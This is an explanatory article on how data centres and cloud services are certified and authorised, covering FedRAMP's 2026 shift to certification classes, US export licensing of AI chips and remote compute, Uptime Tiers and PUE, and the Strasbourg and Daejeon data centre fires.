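# Data centre certification and authorisation: criteria, standards and their use in governing cloud and AI computing

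## What does it mean to certify or authorise a data centre?

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers together with their power supply, cooling and network connections. Some organisations run their own, but many others rent computing, storage or software as a cloud service, which a provider runs in data centres and supplies over a network. Governments, standards bodies and private certifying firms check these sites and services for reliability, security, energy use and ownership. A provider may need a permit to build a data centre, a licence to receive the chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, or a certificate to bid for a public contract.

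A certificate always applies to a particular thing, so a "certified data centre" has not necessarily been checked in every respect. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, calls this thing the "object", meaning the entity to which the requirements apply. It can be an installation, a service, a product, a person or an organisation.

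Certifying or authorising a data centre can involve four objects: the building, the cloud service, the chips, and the customers with their workloads. The building includes its generators, cooling, fire protection and locks, and an inspector can check whether it keeps running when a component fails. The cloud service consists of the software and staff procedures used inside. One service may run across dozens of buildings, and one building may house services from many providers, so a finding about the building does not carry over to the service. The chips are traded across borders, and governments that control their export want to know where they go and who uses them. Workloads are the jobs that customers run on the rented machines. A tenant may use a site for something the exporting country forbids even if the site has excellent generators, a secure service and lawfully imported chips.

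### The vocabulary

A standard is a published set of requirements against which someone can check a site, a service or an organisation. Technical committees at bodies such as ISO and IEC write standards, and following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Meeting a standard does not in itself give a company any status that the standards body could withdraw.

ISO/IEC define an audit as obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils the requirements. After the audit, someone reviews whether it was adequate, decides whether its findings demonstrate that the object meets the requirements and, if they do, issues a certificate stating this.

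The name of the statement depends on who issues it. A provider's statement about its own service is a declaration. Certification is a statement by a third party, which must be independent of the provider and have no interest in using the object itself. A purchaser has such an interest and is therefore a second party, and ISO/IEC have no term for a purchaser's statement. Every certificate has a scope, the range of objects or characteristics it covers, and does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. The certifying body can suspend or withdraw it. The effect of losing a certificate depends on who relied on it. According to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), buyers use certificates to select suppliers and decide who may tender, so a provider without one may be excluded from a competition but remain free to operate.

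Accreditation is a formal statement that a certifying body or assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in doing specified checks. Accreditation bodies issue it, and their authority may come from government, contracts or market acceptance. IAF's *What is certification* (2021) explains that certifying bodies in most countries can work without accreditation, though many seek it as evidence of their competence. According to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a new organisation took over the roles of the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories on 1 January 2026, becoming the single international authority for accreditation. If a scheme requires approved assessors, an assessor that loses approval can no longer work under it. For example, under the current rules of FedRAMP (2026), the US federal programme that certifies cloud services for government agencies, FedRAMP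 must refuse attestations from any independent assessor it does not recognise, and an assessor that loses recognition twice can never regain it.

An authorisation is a decision by a public authority that lets someone use, build, run or supply something, often with conditions. Unlike a certificate, it makes the authority responsible for what may follow. The important one for US federal computing is the authorisation to operate. *Security authorization to operate*, a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this as a senior official's decision to let an information system run and to explicitly accept the risk of running it. According to NIST (2021), a system needs a valid authorisation before it starts and for as long as it runs, so an agency that loses or withdraws one has to switch the system off or authorise it again. Older federal documents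 may call this decision "accreditation", a usage that NIST also lists and that has nothing to do with the competence of assessors.

A licence authorises a particular act that the law otherwise forbids. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issues the licences that matter most for AI data centres. These licences apply to goods and recipients. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the company itself is somewhere else.

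### FedRAMP's change of wording

Confusing these words has practical consequences, and FedRAMP changed its own terms in 2026 for that reason. Until then, it gave approved cloud services a "FedRAMP authorization". In a January 2026 request for comment, FedRAMP described how people misread the phrase. Providers took it to mean a government-wide authorisation to operate, which any agency could rely on at once. Federal employees believed they could use any "authorized" service without oversight from their own agency. Some agency security officials assumed that FedRAMP or another agency was monitoring the service for them, and adopted it without reading the assessment material. FedRAMP gave no figures for how often this happened and acknowledged that the behaviour might be limited. Its account has some outside support from a March 2026 report, cited by FedRAMP, in which the council of federal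 inspectors general described many failures by agencies to meet their responsibilities when using cloud services.

The law had never made FedRAMP's approval an acceptance of risk. In the U.S. Code's *§ 3607. Definitions*, which dates from a 2022 act, Congress defined a "FedRAMP authorization" as "a certification" that a product or service has completed the programme's process or received a provisional approval from its board. *§ 3613. Roles and responsibilities of agencies* may have added to the confusion. It requires an agency to presume that the FedRAMP assessment is adequate for its own authorisation, and an official who remembered only that could easily conclude that the decision had already been made. But the same section leaves the agency responsible for the security of what it uses, and lets the head of the agency demand more where there is a demonstrable need.

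On 4 May FedRAMP (2026) replaced "authorization" with "certification" throughout its public marketplace, and new rules with the same wording followed on 24 June. Four certification classes, A to D, replaced the labels Low, Moderate and High. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that the old labels properly describe how much harm a failure in an agency's own system could do, which only the agency can judge. A class indicates how much assurance material the agency will have to work with. This scheme is simpler than the one FedRAMP proposed in January, which had two labels, "Certified" for services under its older process and "Validated" for those under its newer one, each with six levels. FedRAMP stressed then that the proposed levels did not measure a service's overall security.

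"Certification" is closer to what FedRAMP does, although it does not fit ISO/IEC's definitions exactly. ISO/IEC's examples of second parties include central government procurement organisations and others that represent users. FedRAMP is part of the General Services Administration, works on behalf of the purchasing agencies, and makes the final assessment itself. Its statement is therefore arguably a second-party statement, made for the purchaser, and ISO/IEC have no name for statements of that kind.

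Each agency still makes its own authorisation decision. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) requires agencies to complete the authorisation process for any federal system that uses a certified service. FedRAMP also tells them never to authorise the cloud service on its own. The agency should instead authorise its own system, to which the service is external, after considering the information it will process, the settings it has chosen and the controls its staff must operate. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026) bars the department's buyers from requiring an existing FedRAMP certification in tender documents. The winning bidder must still supply a security assessment report, data flow diagrams, an asset inventory and vulnerability scans, and the service cannot go live until the department has authorised it.

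A provider can lose its certification for failing to answer emails about security. In July FedRAMP (2026) sent a test email to the security contact of each certified service and received replies for 652 of them. For ten, including services from Accenture Federal Services and Aruba Networks, nobody answered even after repeated messages and attempts to reach them through the agencies that used the services. FedRAMP announced that it would revoke those certifications on 5 August unless the providers submitted a plan to fix the problem. Agencies make their own authorisation decisions, so if a certification were revoked, each agency using the service would have to decide whether to keep accepting the risk.

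### A site with 10,000 chips

Suppose a company from outside the United States builds a site in Malaysia, installs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and rents half of them to a ministry and half to an AI developer. The company needs permission to build and a supply of electricity, as it would for any large industrial site. It may also have to disclose its chip imports and power use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to do so.

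The US government regulates exports of the chips. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for recipients with US headquarters or a US parent, subject to reporting. The company in the example does not qualify for it.

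The same rule applies to tenants. BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), summed across chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to or for a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates that to about 750 H100 chips, or 16,000 TPP each. At that rate, the whole site has 160 million TPP, about 13 times the threshold, and the developer's half has 80 million. If the developer has a Chinese parent, the licence requirement applies. Splitting the work between sites would not avoid it, because the threshold applies to the combined TPP of linked data centres.

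Suppliers therefore have to find out who the tenants are. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre will not hand over information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already in place can need a new authorisation if the use of their computing power changes. A Chinese takeover of the developer a year after delivery would seem to be such a change.

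The ministry is subject to its own government's rules. In the table, these are assumed to follow the American pattern, in which one body certifies the service and the ministry then authorises its own system.

| Approval that the site may need | Who gives it | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Planning permission and a grid connection | Public authorities and the electricity network operator | Security of the service; identity of the tenants |
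| Certificate for power and cooling, usually voluntary | A private certifying body | Software, remote access by staff, tenants |
| Certificate for information security management | A certifying body, with or without accreditation | Any service or site outside the certificate's scope |
| Certification of the cloud service for government use | A government programme, usually with an assessor's report | How the ministry configures and uses the service |
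| Authorisation to operate the ministry's system | A senior official of the ministry | What the AI developer does in its half |
| Export licence to ship the chips to Malaysia | BIS | Reliability of the building; safety of the ministry's data |
| Export licence to serve a restricted customer | BIS | Training by developers with owners in other countries |

None of these approvals covers what the developer's model will be able to do. Under the BIS rule, the nature of the work matters only in limited cases. Katten notes that the rule applies when a tenant from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company, and The Vanguard USA reports an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products. A developer with no ties to a restricted company could use all 10,000 chips to train any model it liked without needing a licence under the new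 data centre control.

### Why governments act

Data centres are certified partly because buyers cannot inspect them for themselves. The machines may be in another country, and a cloud provider could hardly admit an inspection team from each of its clients. Government departments face this problem on a large scale. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (2024), from the White House budget office (OMB), envisages agencies working with many thousands of cloud services while running less equipment of their own. A single assessment that all agencies can reuse costs less than a separate assessment by each, and is probably more thorough than most could manage alone.

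Failures also harm people who never chose the provider. When a hospital's records go offline or a tax authority's data leaks, patients and taxpayers suffer much of the harm, and a provider that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. Official definitions of authorisation have widened to account for this harm. The older definitions listed by NIST cover risk to the agency's operations, to its assets and to individuals. The one NIST takes from a 2016 government-wide policy adds risk to other organisations and the nation.

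Export licences, by contrast, mainly protect others from the customer. The November 2026 rule treats computing power as a strategic good, whether a company buys the chips or rents them remotely. Its stated aim, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to stop certain foreign actors from using advanced computing power based on US technology to threaten American security and foreign policy interests. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the rule and wrote it. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or by adding companies to its trade blacklist.

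## What do standards for the building and its power supply measure?

Standards for data centre buildings mostly measure how much of the power and cooling equipment can be out of service without shutting down the computers. The best-known scale comes from the Uptime Institute, a private company that has sorted data centres into Tiers I to IV since the mid-1990s. According to Uptime Institute (2021), the Tiers specify results, and the owner can choose the technology.

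Engineers use the letter N for the capacity that the computers need. If a site needs four chillers at full load, N is four, and an "N+1" site has five. The table combines descriptions from Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* with equipment maker Siemens's summary of Uptime's requirements.

| Tier | Capacity | Power paths | Maintenance without a shutdown | Effect of a sudden failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
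| I, basic | N | One | No | Stops or disrupts the site |
| II, redundant components | N+1 | One | Only for some components | A spare may take over; a broken path disrupts the site |
| III, concurrently maintainable | N+1 | One active and one alternate in the main supply; two active near the computers | Yes, for every component and path | May still disrupt the site |
| IV, fault tolerant | N left after any failure | Two active throughout | Yes | Computers keep running |

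Tier IV also requires continuous cooling, and compartments that stop a fire or burst pipe in one system from damaging its backup. Most owners choose Tier III, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications*. Matt Stansberry of the Uptime Institute told the magazine that Tier III lets staff avoid "hot work", or maintenance on live equipment.

A Tier does not guarantee a particular number of hours of service. In 2009, Uptime removed its figures for expected annual downtime because how staff run a site can matter more than how well it is designed. The older interpretation still appears in official documents. *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), by BEA-RI, the French bureau that investigates industrial accidents, describes the Tiers as ranking data centres by their rate of availability.

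TIA-942, from the US Telecommunications Industry Association, has four similar levels called ratings. It covers cabling and the structure of the building as well as power and cooling, and its requirements are more detailed than Uptime's. A site can earn a different rating for each of these areas, and its overall rating is the lowest of them. "Tier III" and "Rated-3" are therefore separate claims, although sellers often treat them as the same in their marketing.

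The European standard is EN 50600, from which ISO and IEC developed the international series ISO/IEC 22237. Both have separate parts for construction, power, cooling, cabling and security. The owner analyses the risks to the business, then chooses one of four availability classes, which range from a single power path without spares to several paths that can tolerate a fault. Protection against intruders and fire has its own classes, so a site can have a high class for power and a low one for physical protection.

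### Certifying the design and certifying the site

Uptime issues separate certificates for the design documents, the constructed facility and the way staff operate it. For the design certificate, which lasts two years, its consultants review the drawings and confirm that a building that follows them would reach the intended Tier. For the facility certificate, they visit the finished site, compare the equipment with the drawings and watch tests, ending with one in which they cut the power.

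A design certificate alone shows little about the building itself. Uptime says that builders carry out more than 85% of designs incorrectly. This figure is weak evidence about data centres in general, because it comes from Uptime's own experience and Uptime sells the inspection that finds the errors. It also doesn't measure how many of the errors would ever stop a computer. No other organisation may certify a site against the Tiers. Uptime argues that this keeps the results consistent and that it has no stake in them because it does not design, build or run data centres, but the owners who want the certificates are its customers.

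The operations certificate covers staffing, training, maintenance and planning. Uptime attributes more than 70% of downtime to human error. In its 2021 survey of nearly 1,000 operators, more than 75% said they could have prevented their latest outage.

### The arithmetic of two supplies

Suppose a data centre has two power supplies, either of which can carry the whole load. Each works 99.9% of the time, so the chance that it is down at any moment is 0.001. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are down is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The computers would be without power for almost nine hours a year with one supply and about 32 seconds a year with two.

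This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the two supplies fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of each supply's downtime comes from events that stop both, such as a fire or a flood. The chance that both are down because of a shared event at any given moment is then 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. Coinciding separate failures add less than one in a million. The computers would then lose power for about 53 minutes a year, about 100 times as long as if the supplies failed independently. A third supply exposed to the same events would barely reduce this time.

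An average also does not show how long a single failure lasts. Availability of 99.9% can mean a few minutes of downtime every week, or 260 years without interruption followed by a 95-day outage. South Korea's government needed 95 days to restore all its services after the 2025 fire in Daejeon.

### Strasbourg, March 2021

OVHcloud, a French cloud provider, had ample backup power in Strasbourg. BEA-RI lists two redundant 20,000-volt grid connections, diesel generators and rooms full of lead batteries. Shortly after midnight on 10 March 2021, fire broke out almost simultaneously in a power-conditioning unit and in the batteries connected to it, which were in another room. The fire destroyed the SBG2 building and four of the twelve rooms in the neighbouring SBG1. Nobody was hurt. At worst, about 3.6 million websites were offline.

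The backup power then hindered the firefighters, who could not use large amounts of water until the electricity was off. The site had no easily accessible master switch. The generators started automatically when the mains failed, so staff had to disable them first, and the batteries stayed live for about 20 minutes longer. All of SBG2 was burning by the time the site was electrically safe, which BEA-RI estimates was at around 2:30, an hour and a half after the fire service arrived.

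BEA-RI did not establish what started the fire, although technicians had recently serviced the power unit because of unexplained faults and a sensor near it had recorded a rise in humidity. The investigators were more definite about why the fire spread. None of the five buildings had automatic extinguishing, SBG2 had wooden floors, and the one public hydrant delivered too little water. In its published reply, OVH pointed out that no regulation required automatic extinguishing, and that the industry's fire safety guide appeared ten years after it designed SBG2. However, BEA-RI found that the battery rooms should have met fire-resistance requirements, though it could not say whether this would have changed the outcome.

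Business Insurance's *Fire at data center expected to cost $122 million* (2021) put the loss at €105 million, much of it set aside for possible customer claims, and reported that OVHcloud had recovered €58 million from insurers. The fire affected nearly 65,000 customers. Some had paid for backups and lost those too. DatacenterDynamics' *OVHcloud ordered to pay 250k to two customers who lost data* describes one such customer, Bati Courtage, a commercial property firm whose backups were in the same building as its server.

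The site had held at least one certificate. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 Information Security Management Certificate of Approval* (2018) lists SBG1 and SBG2 among the locations of OVH's private cloud service. It was valid until 4 March 2021, six days before the fire, so OVH would have needed a renewal to be certified when the fire broke out. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to assess and manage risks to its information, but it sets no fire rating for floors. BEA-RI's account of the power supply explains the Tier system but does not assign the site a Tier.

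### Daejeon, September 2025

The South Korean government ran hundreds of its systems from a data centre in Daejeon. On 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery exploded there while workers were moving backup batteries to the basement. *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that state auditors found the work had passed through two layers of subcontracting to two unlicensed firms, and that the data centre had never checked whether they were licensed. Kim's *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* adds that the workers had switched off only one of the eight battery breakers and had not properly insulated the cables they disconnected. The auditors concluded that sparks from this work started the fire.

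Tier III is meant to allow planned maintenance of this kind without a shutdown. A second power path lets staff isolate the equipment they are working on, but they still have to do it. The failure in Daejeon therefore falls mainly under Uptime's operations certificate. Neither The Korea Times nor Kim mentions a certificate for the building when describing the audit. Segye Ilbo's *보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다* reports that the fire authorities decided in April 2024 to inspect the computer rooms, and that a manager refused because the rooms were a security zone, but The Korea Times dates the decision to five months before the fire.

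Most of the systems that went down had not burned. The day after the fire, Sakshi Post's *South Korea* reported that 647 were offline and that officials had shut them down as a precaution because the fire had disabled temperature and humidity control. A day later, Sakshi Post reported that 96 were presumed damaged. The government later raised the total offline from 647 to 709. According to Kim, only 54 of these had a disaster recovery system, and staff used only seven of them in the recovery. Of 690 backup facilities, 237 were in the same room as the originals, and in some cases both copies burned.

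The data centre had estimated its direct losses at 59.7 billion won. The auditors' estimate was 351.1 billion won, or about $260 million, because they included the cost to society, which made up most of the total. In October 2026 the government announced plans to spread the systems over more sites. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reports that the 76 most important systems will run at two separate data centres, and that the government aims to restore their service within an hour.

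### Power usage effectiveness

Building standards also cover energy, and saving energy can conflict with fire safety. OVHcloud designed SBG2 with openings that let outside air flow through and cool the servers cheaply. On the night of the fire, smoke spread through the same openings to every floor within 15 minutes. BEA-RI notes that operators use low energy overheads as a selling point, and they quote power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A perfect score is 1.0, and some governments make a maximum PUE a condition of a permit.

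Suppose the Malaysian site with 10,000 chips draws 10 megawatts for its computing equipment and another 2 for cooling, electrical losses and lighting. Its PUE is 12 ÷ 10, or 1.2. *Plateau That Never Comes* (Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) gives a PUE of about 1.1 to 1.2 for large data centres, so the site would be typical.

If the operator replaced some of its chillers with equipment that cools by evaporating water, and saved 1 megawatt, the PUE would fall to 1.1. PUE does not reflect the water used or the source of the electricity. At a PUE of 1.2, the site uses about 105,000 megawatt-hours a year, which would produce roughly 84,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a coal-heavy grid (0.8 kg per kilowatt-hour) and about 5,300 tonnes on a clean one (0.05 kg per kilowatt-hour).

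PUE also doesn't distinguish idle servers from busy ones. If the operator switched off 2 megawatts of idle machines and the overhead stayed the same, total consumption would fall from 12 megawatts to 10, but PUE would worsen from 1.2 to 1.25. PUE can also improve while consumption rises. Doubling the original computing load while cutting PUE to 1.1 would raise total consumption to 22 megawatts. Gujral and colleagues argue that the industry presents such improvements as evidence of sustainability while its total electricity use keeps rising. PUE can only show waste in the running of a building, and they accept that it is useful for finding that waste.

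### Facility criteria in US law

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023* (2023) called for minimum requirements for both reliability and energy in new federal data centres, covering uptime percentage, on-site generation, access to multiple transmission paths and sustainable energy. Congress passed a version of it in December 2023 as part of the annual defence act.

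The White House budget office (OMB) then declined to set a single uptime figure for all agencies. In *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act*, Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, reasoned that agencies' missions differ too much for one figure. Each agency had to work out how long and how often it could tolerate its systems being down, and set a minimum uptime for each data centre. Martorana cited TIA-942 and Uptime's Tier standard as examples of good practice but required neither. The rules generally did not apply to commercial cloud providers' own data centres.

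Few agencies did the analysis. GAO's *Federal Data Centers*, published by Congress's audit office in November 2026, found that only two of the 21 agencies with data centres had fully met the availability requirement, and that none had met every requirement that applied to it. Many could not show that they had a process for deciding how much downtime was tolerable. MeriTalk's *GAO Asks Congress to Revisit Federal Data Center Law* reports that OMB's requirements expired on 30 September 2026 and the provisions behind them on 1 October. The deadline for data centres that agencies ran themselves had been 14 January, so the requirements were binding on those sites for less than nine months. GAO has asked Congress to renew or replace the law, partly because of the growing demand for AI computing.

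### Do the same standards suit AI training?

OMB's method gives an unusual answer for a site that trains AI models, because a power failure there destroys little work. Chips fail during long training runs anyway, so developers regularly save the state of a run and can restart from the last copy. Suppose that all 10,000 chips in the example are training a model on a single power supply with 99.9% availability, which means the power is off for almost nine hours a year. If those hours are spread over ten failures, and repeating work and restarting takes another hour each time, the site loses about 19 hours, or 0.2% of the year. On these assumptions, a second supply is worth buying only if it adds less than about 0.2% to the annual cost of the site.

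If the ministry that rents half the chips uses them to answer emergency calls, people could die during an hour's interruption. Uptime itself advises owners to match the Tier to the application and warns that a Tier IV site is not always better than a Tier II one. Martorana similarly argued that programmers can often design ordinary software to survive a failure more cheaply than builders can prevent one.

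A training run can restart only if its saved state survives, so a developer that keeps its copies beside the chips has the same weakness as Bati Courtage. The chips are harder to replace. At an assumed $25,000 each, 10,000 of them cost $250 million. A fire could destroy them regardless of how many power supplies the site had. The owner of a training site might therefore reasonably accept a Tier I power supply but still pay for the compartments that Uptime requires only at Tier IV.

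## How does the United States government approve a cloud service?

FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and each US federal agency that uses one authorises its own system. Under Rev5, the older of FedRAMP's two main routes, an agency usually has to commit itself before FedRAMP will certify the service. The newer route, FedRAMP 20x, removes that requirement and changes what counts as evidence.

FedRAMP began in 2011, when the Obama administration told agencies to use cloud services wherever they were secure, reliable and cost-effective. ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* explains that agencies had previously vetted each service separately and sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. Congress wrote the programme into law at the end of 2022. According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, OMB rescinded the programme's original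 policy in July 2024. OMB told FedRAMP to list many more services, automate its reviews and stop giving companies reasons to build separate versions of their products for government.

### One provider on the older route

Suppose a small company sells software that tracks benefit claims. The company runs it on machines rented from a larger cloud provider, and a federal agency wants to use the software.

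The company first works out which parts of its service the assessment must cover. These include the software, the databases that hold the claims, and outside services that handle the same data, such as the rented machines. Since 2 November, FedRAMP has listed these outside services on its Marketplace, a public online catalogue, so buyers can see which ones lack their own certificate (FedRAMP, 2026).

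The company then goes through a list of security controls, which are safeguards that an organisation must have in place. NIST publishes a catalogue of these controls called SP 800-53, and Rev5 is named after its fifth revision. One control, AC-2(3), requires an organisation to disable a user account within a set time if the account has expired, no longer belongs to anyone, breaks the organisation's policy or has been inactive for a set period. NIST leaves both times blank. The company might choose one day for disabling accounts and 90 days for inactivity, and meet the control with a nightly program that checks when each user last logged in.

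FedRAMP used to fill in most of these blanks itself, but it has now removed most of its values and expects providers to choose their own. It wants providers to compete on quality instead of settling for the most lenient value it would accept.

The number of controls depends on the certification class. FedRAMP (2026) lists about 155 for Class B and about 320 for Class C, and AC-2(3) appears only from Class C upwards. Some controls concern the building. Class B requires fire protection, and Class C adds automatic fire suppression, an emergency power shutoff and backup storage away from the main site. The Strasbourg fire showed why all three matter. The claims company would depend on its larger provider for most of these safeguards.

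Next, an independent assessor tests the controls. FedRAMP must recognise the assessor, but the company hires and pays it. The assessment must be no more than three months old when the company applies, though the assessor can update one that is between three and nine months old by reviewing only what has changed. FedRAMP no longer lets assessors submit applications for companies, because this left people unsure who was responsible for the contents. The company is responsible for the whole application, including the parts that others wrote.

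The agency, known as the sponsor, then reviews the material, and a senior official signs an authorisation to operate. The sponsor must send FedRAMP the signed letter. Under this rule the sponsor authorises the cloud service itself, which fits poorly with FedRAMP's advice that agencies should authorise only their own systems. Sponsors do a lot of work that benefits later users. In FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), FedRAMP's security director, Nicole Thompson, said many providers got stuck at this stage because the first authorisation was such a large task for an agency.

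Finally, FedRAMP reviews the package and marks the service as certified on the Marketplace. The company must be listed there before it can apply.

### Continuing checks

A provider can lose its certification if it stops reporting. FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules, published in June 2026, set new reporting duties for both routes, although most of them apply to existing services only from January 2027. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that providers must report every quarter on incidents, planned changes, the agencies that use the service directly and the weaknesses the provider has decided to accept.

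How much notice a change requires depends on its risk. For the claims company, moving its database to another cloud provider would probably count as a "transformative" change, which requires 30 business days' notice. The company would not need to announce a routine software patch.

FedRAMP used to require providers to report any security incident within an hour. The deadline now ranges from 15 minutes for a serious incident in a Class D service to one business day for a minor one in Class A or B. Providers must now report an incident only if it has affected, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal data, whereas a potential effect used to be enough. They report outages separately, on a status page that agencies can see.

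An independent assessor returns every year, and FedRAMP tests each provider's security inbox. FedRAMP introduced rules for these inboxes in late 2025, after providers missed its messages about a government emergency directive because they had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems.

### Microsoft and the missing diagrams

The review of GCC High, Microsoft's version of Office 365 for sensitive government work, shows how the older route could go wrong. ProPublica reports that the Justice Department authorised GCC High in early 2020 and soon used it throughout the department. When the application reached FedRAMP that April, reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers. Microsoft replied that this was too challenging, and later sent material that the reviewers found incomplete. By October 2023, the reviewers had spent 480 hours and held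 18 technical sessions but still could not see how the service protected its data. FedRAMP ended the review for that reason, but later approved the service anyway.

Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, blamed FedRAMP for never setting a standard for the diagrams. Microsoft maintains that its cloud products meet federal requirements. The Justice Department had already deployed the service and could not easily stop using it, so it had a strong interest in FedRAMP approving it.

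A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, two assessors that Microsoft hired, had privately admitted struggling to get the information they needed. Kratos said it would never approve a product it could not fully vet. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence, which suggests that it did not expect them always to criticise a paying client in writing.

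### Key Security Indicators

FedRAMP announced 20x in March 2025 and opened it to all providers through the Consolidated Rules. Under 20x, providers show that they achieve security outcomes that FedRAMP calls Key Security Indicators. C1Secure (2026), which sells software for managing the process, counts 46 indicators in ten groups.

One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires a provider to use automation to securely manage the lifecycle and privileges of all accounts, roles and groups. The document links this indicator to ten controls in NIST's catalogue, including AC-2(3). The indicator sets no deadline for disabling an account and does not prescribe a tool.

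For Class C, the claims company would need at least two automated ways of checking this indicator. It might choose these:

- Every hour, a program compares the active accounts with the personnel department's list of current staff, disables the account of anyone who has left and records how long this took.
- Every night, a second program tries to log in with a sample of disabled accounts and records whether the system refuses.

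Suppose 40 people leave in six months. The first program disables 39 accounts within an hour and the last one after three days, because the personnel department updated its list late. All of the second program's attempts to log in fail. The company would give its customers and FedRAMP these results, including the late case, and explain why it chose the checks. Its independent assessor would examine whether the programs do what the company says.

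Under the older method, Rev5, an assessor might read the company's policy on accounts and inspect a sample of those accounts. FedRAMP describes Rev5 as a point-in-time assessment that relies mainly on paperwork. A fault that appears a week after one assessment can remain until the next, whereas an hourly check could find it the same day.

Some evidence must also be machine-readable, meaning that software can interpret it. FedRAMP uses JSON, a common text format that labels each piece of data, and publishes templates for the information it requires. An agency could use these files to compare services or to trigger an alert when a result changes. Rev5 providers must also replace their Word and Excel templates with files of this kind. They will submit a record of the security decisions they have made instead of a plan describing the security they intend to have.

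### Classes A to D

Higher classes require more automation and longer records. The table shows FedRAMP's rules and the number of 20x certifications in early November 2026, as reported in FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

| Class | Former label | Automated checks for each indicator | Record of past results | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
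| A | None | Optional | Optional | 7 |
| B | Low | At least one recommended | Recommended | 12, all from the pilot |
| C | Moderate | At least two | Six months | 1 under the full rules, about 14 from the pilot |
| D | High | At least four | 18 months | None |

A provider can apply for Class C or D for a new service before the service has a long enough record, if the provider has mechanisms in place to collect one and agrees to meet the requirement.

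Class A is meant for companies that plan to earn a higher class later. The applicant must have passed another recognised assessment within the past 12 months. This can be an earlier FedRAMP assessment, a GovRAMP assessment (a similar scheme for state and local governments) or a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an accounting firm tests whether a company's controls worked over a period. The company must also address seven of the Key Security Indicators, including the one on accounts. A fresh assessment by a FedRAMP-recognised assessor is optional, so an agency that sees only the word "certified" could be looking at a service that no FedRAMP-recognised assessor has examined recently.

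The Defense Department has a separate scale of "impact levels", numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6. Level 2 is for public and other less sensitive information, levels 4 and 5 are for controlled unclassified information, and level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. The department builds on FedRAMP's assessment but adds its own requirements at the higher levels, so a Class D certificate alone does not qualify a service for level 5. GovDataHosting, a hosting company, says people constantly confused these levels with FedRAMP's old Moderate and High labels.

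### Applying without a sponsor

On the 20x route, the claims company can apply to FedRAMP directly, without finding an agency willing to go first. Thompson said FedRAMP hopes this will attract start-ups that would otherwise have put off selling to the government until they had more money.

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set 3 August 2026 as the opening date for Class A applications and 31 August for Classes B and C. On 10 August, FedRAMP also opened a temporary Rev5 route that does not require a sponsor, for companies that had lost their sponsor or had already passed FedRAMP's older readiness review. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that the Class D pilot should start by the end of March 2027.

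FedRAMP will accept no new Rev5 certifications after 11 June 2027. Existing ones will remain valid until at least 31 December 2028 unless the government directs otherwise. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026), another law firm's summary, treats the 2028 date as the end of Rev5, but FedRAMP has only promised not to end it sooner. Rev5 providers must also comply with the Consolidated Rules, which become mandatory on 1 January 2027. The last grace periods end on 1 February 2028, after which services that do not comply will lose their certification.

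### Time, numbers and cost

FedRAMP has become much faster, though so far mostly on the older route. In October 2024, final approval took more than a year and sometimes nearly two, according to FedRAMP (2025). Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. By June 2025, FedRAMP was approving services within 30 days of submission and had approved 104 since October (FedRAMP, 2025). The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, estimated a slightly longer wait of about five weeks (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025).

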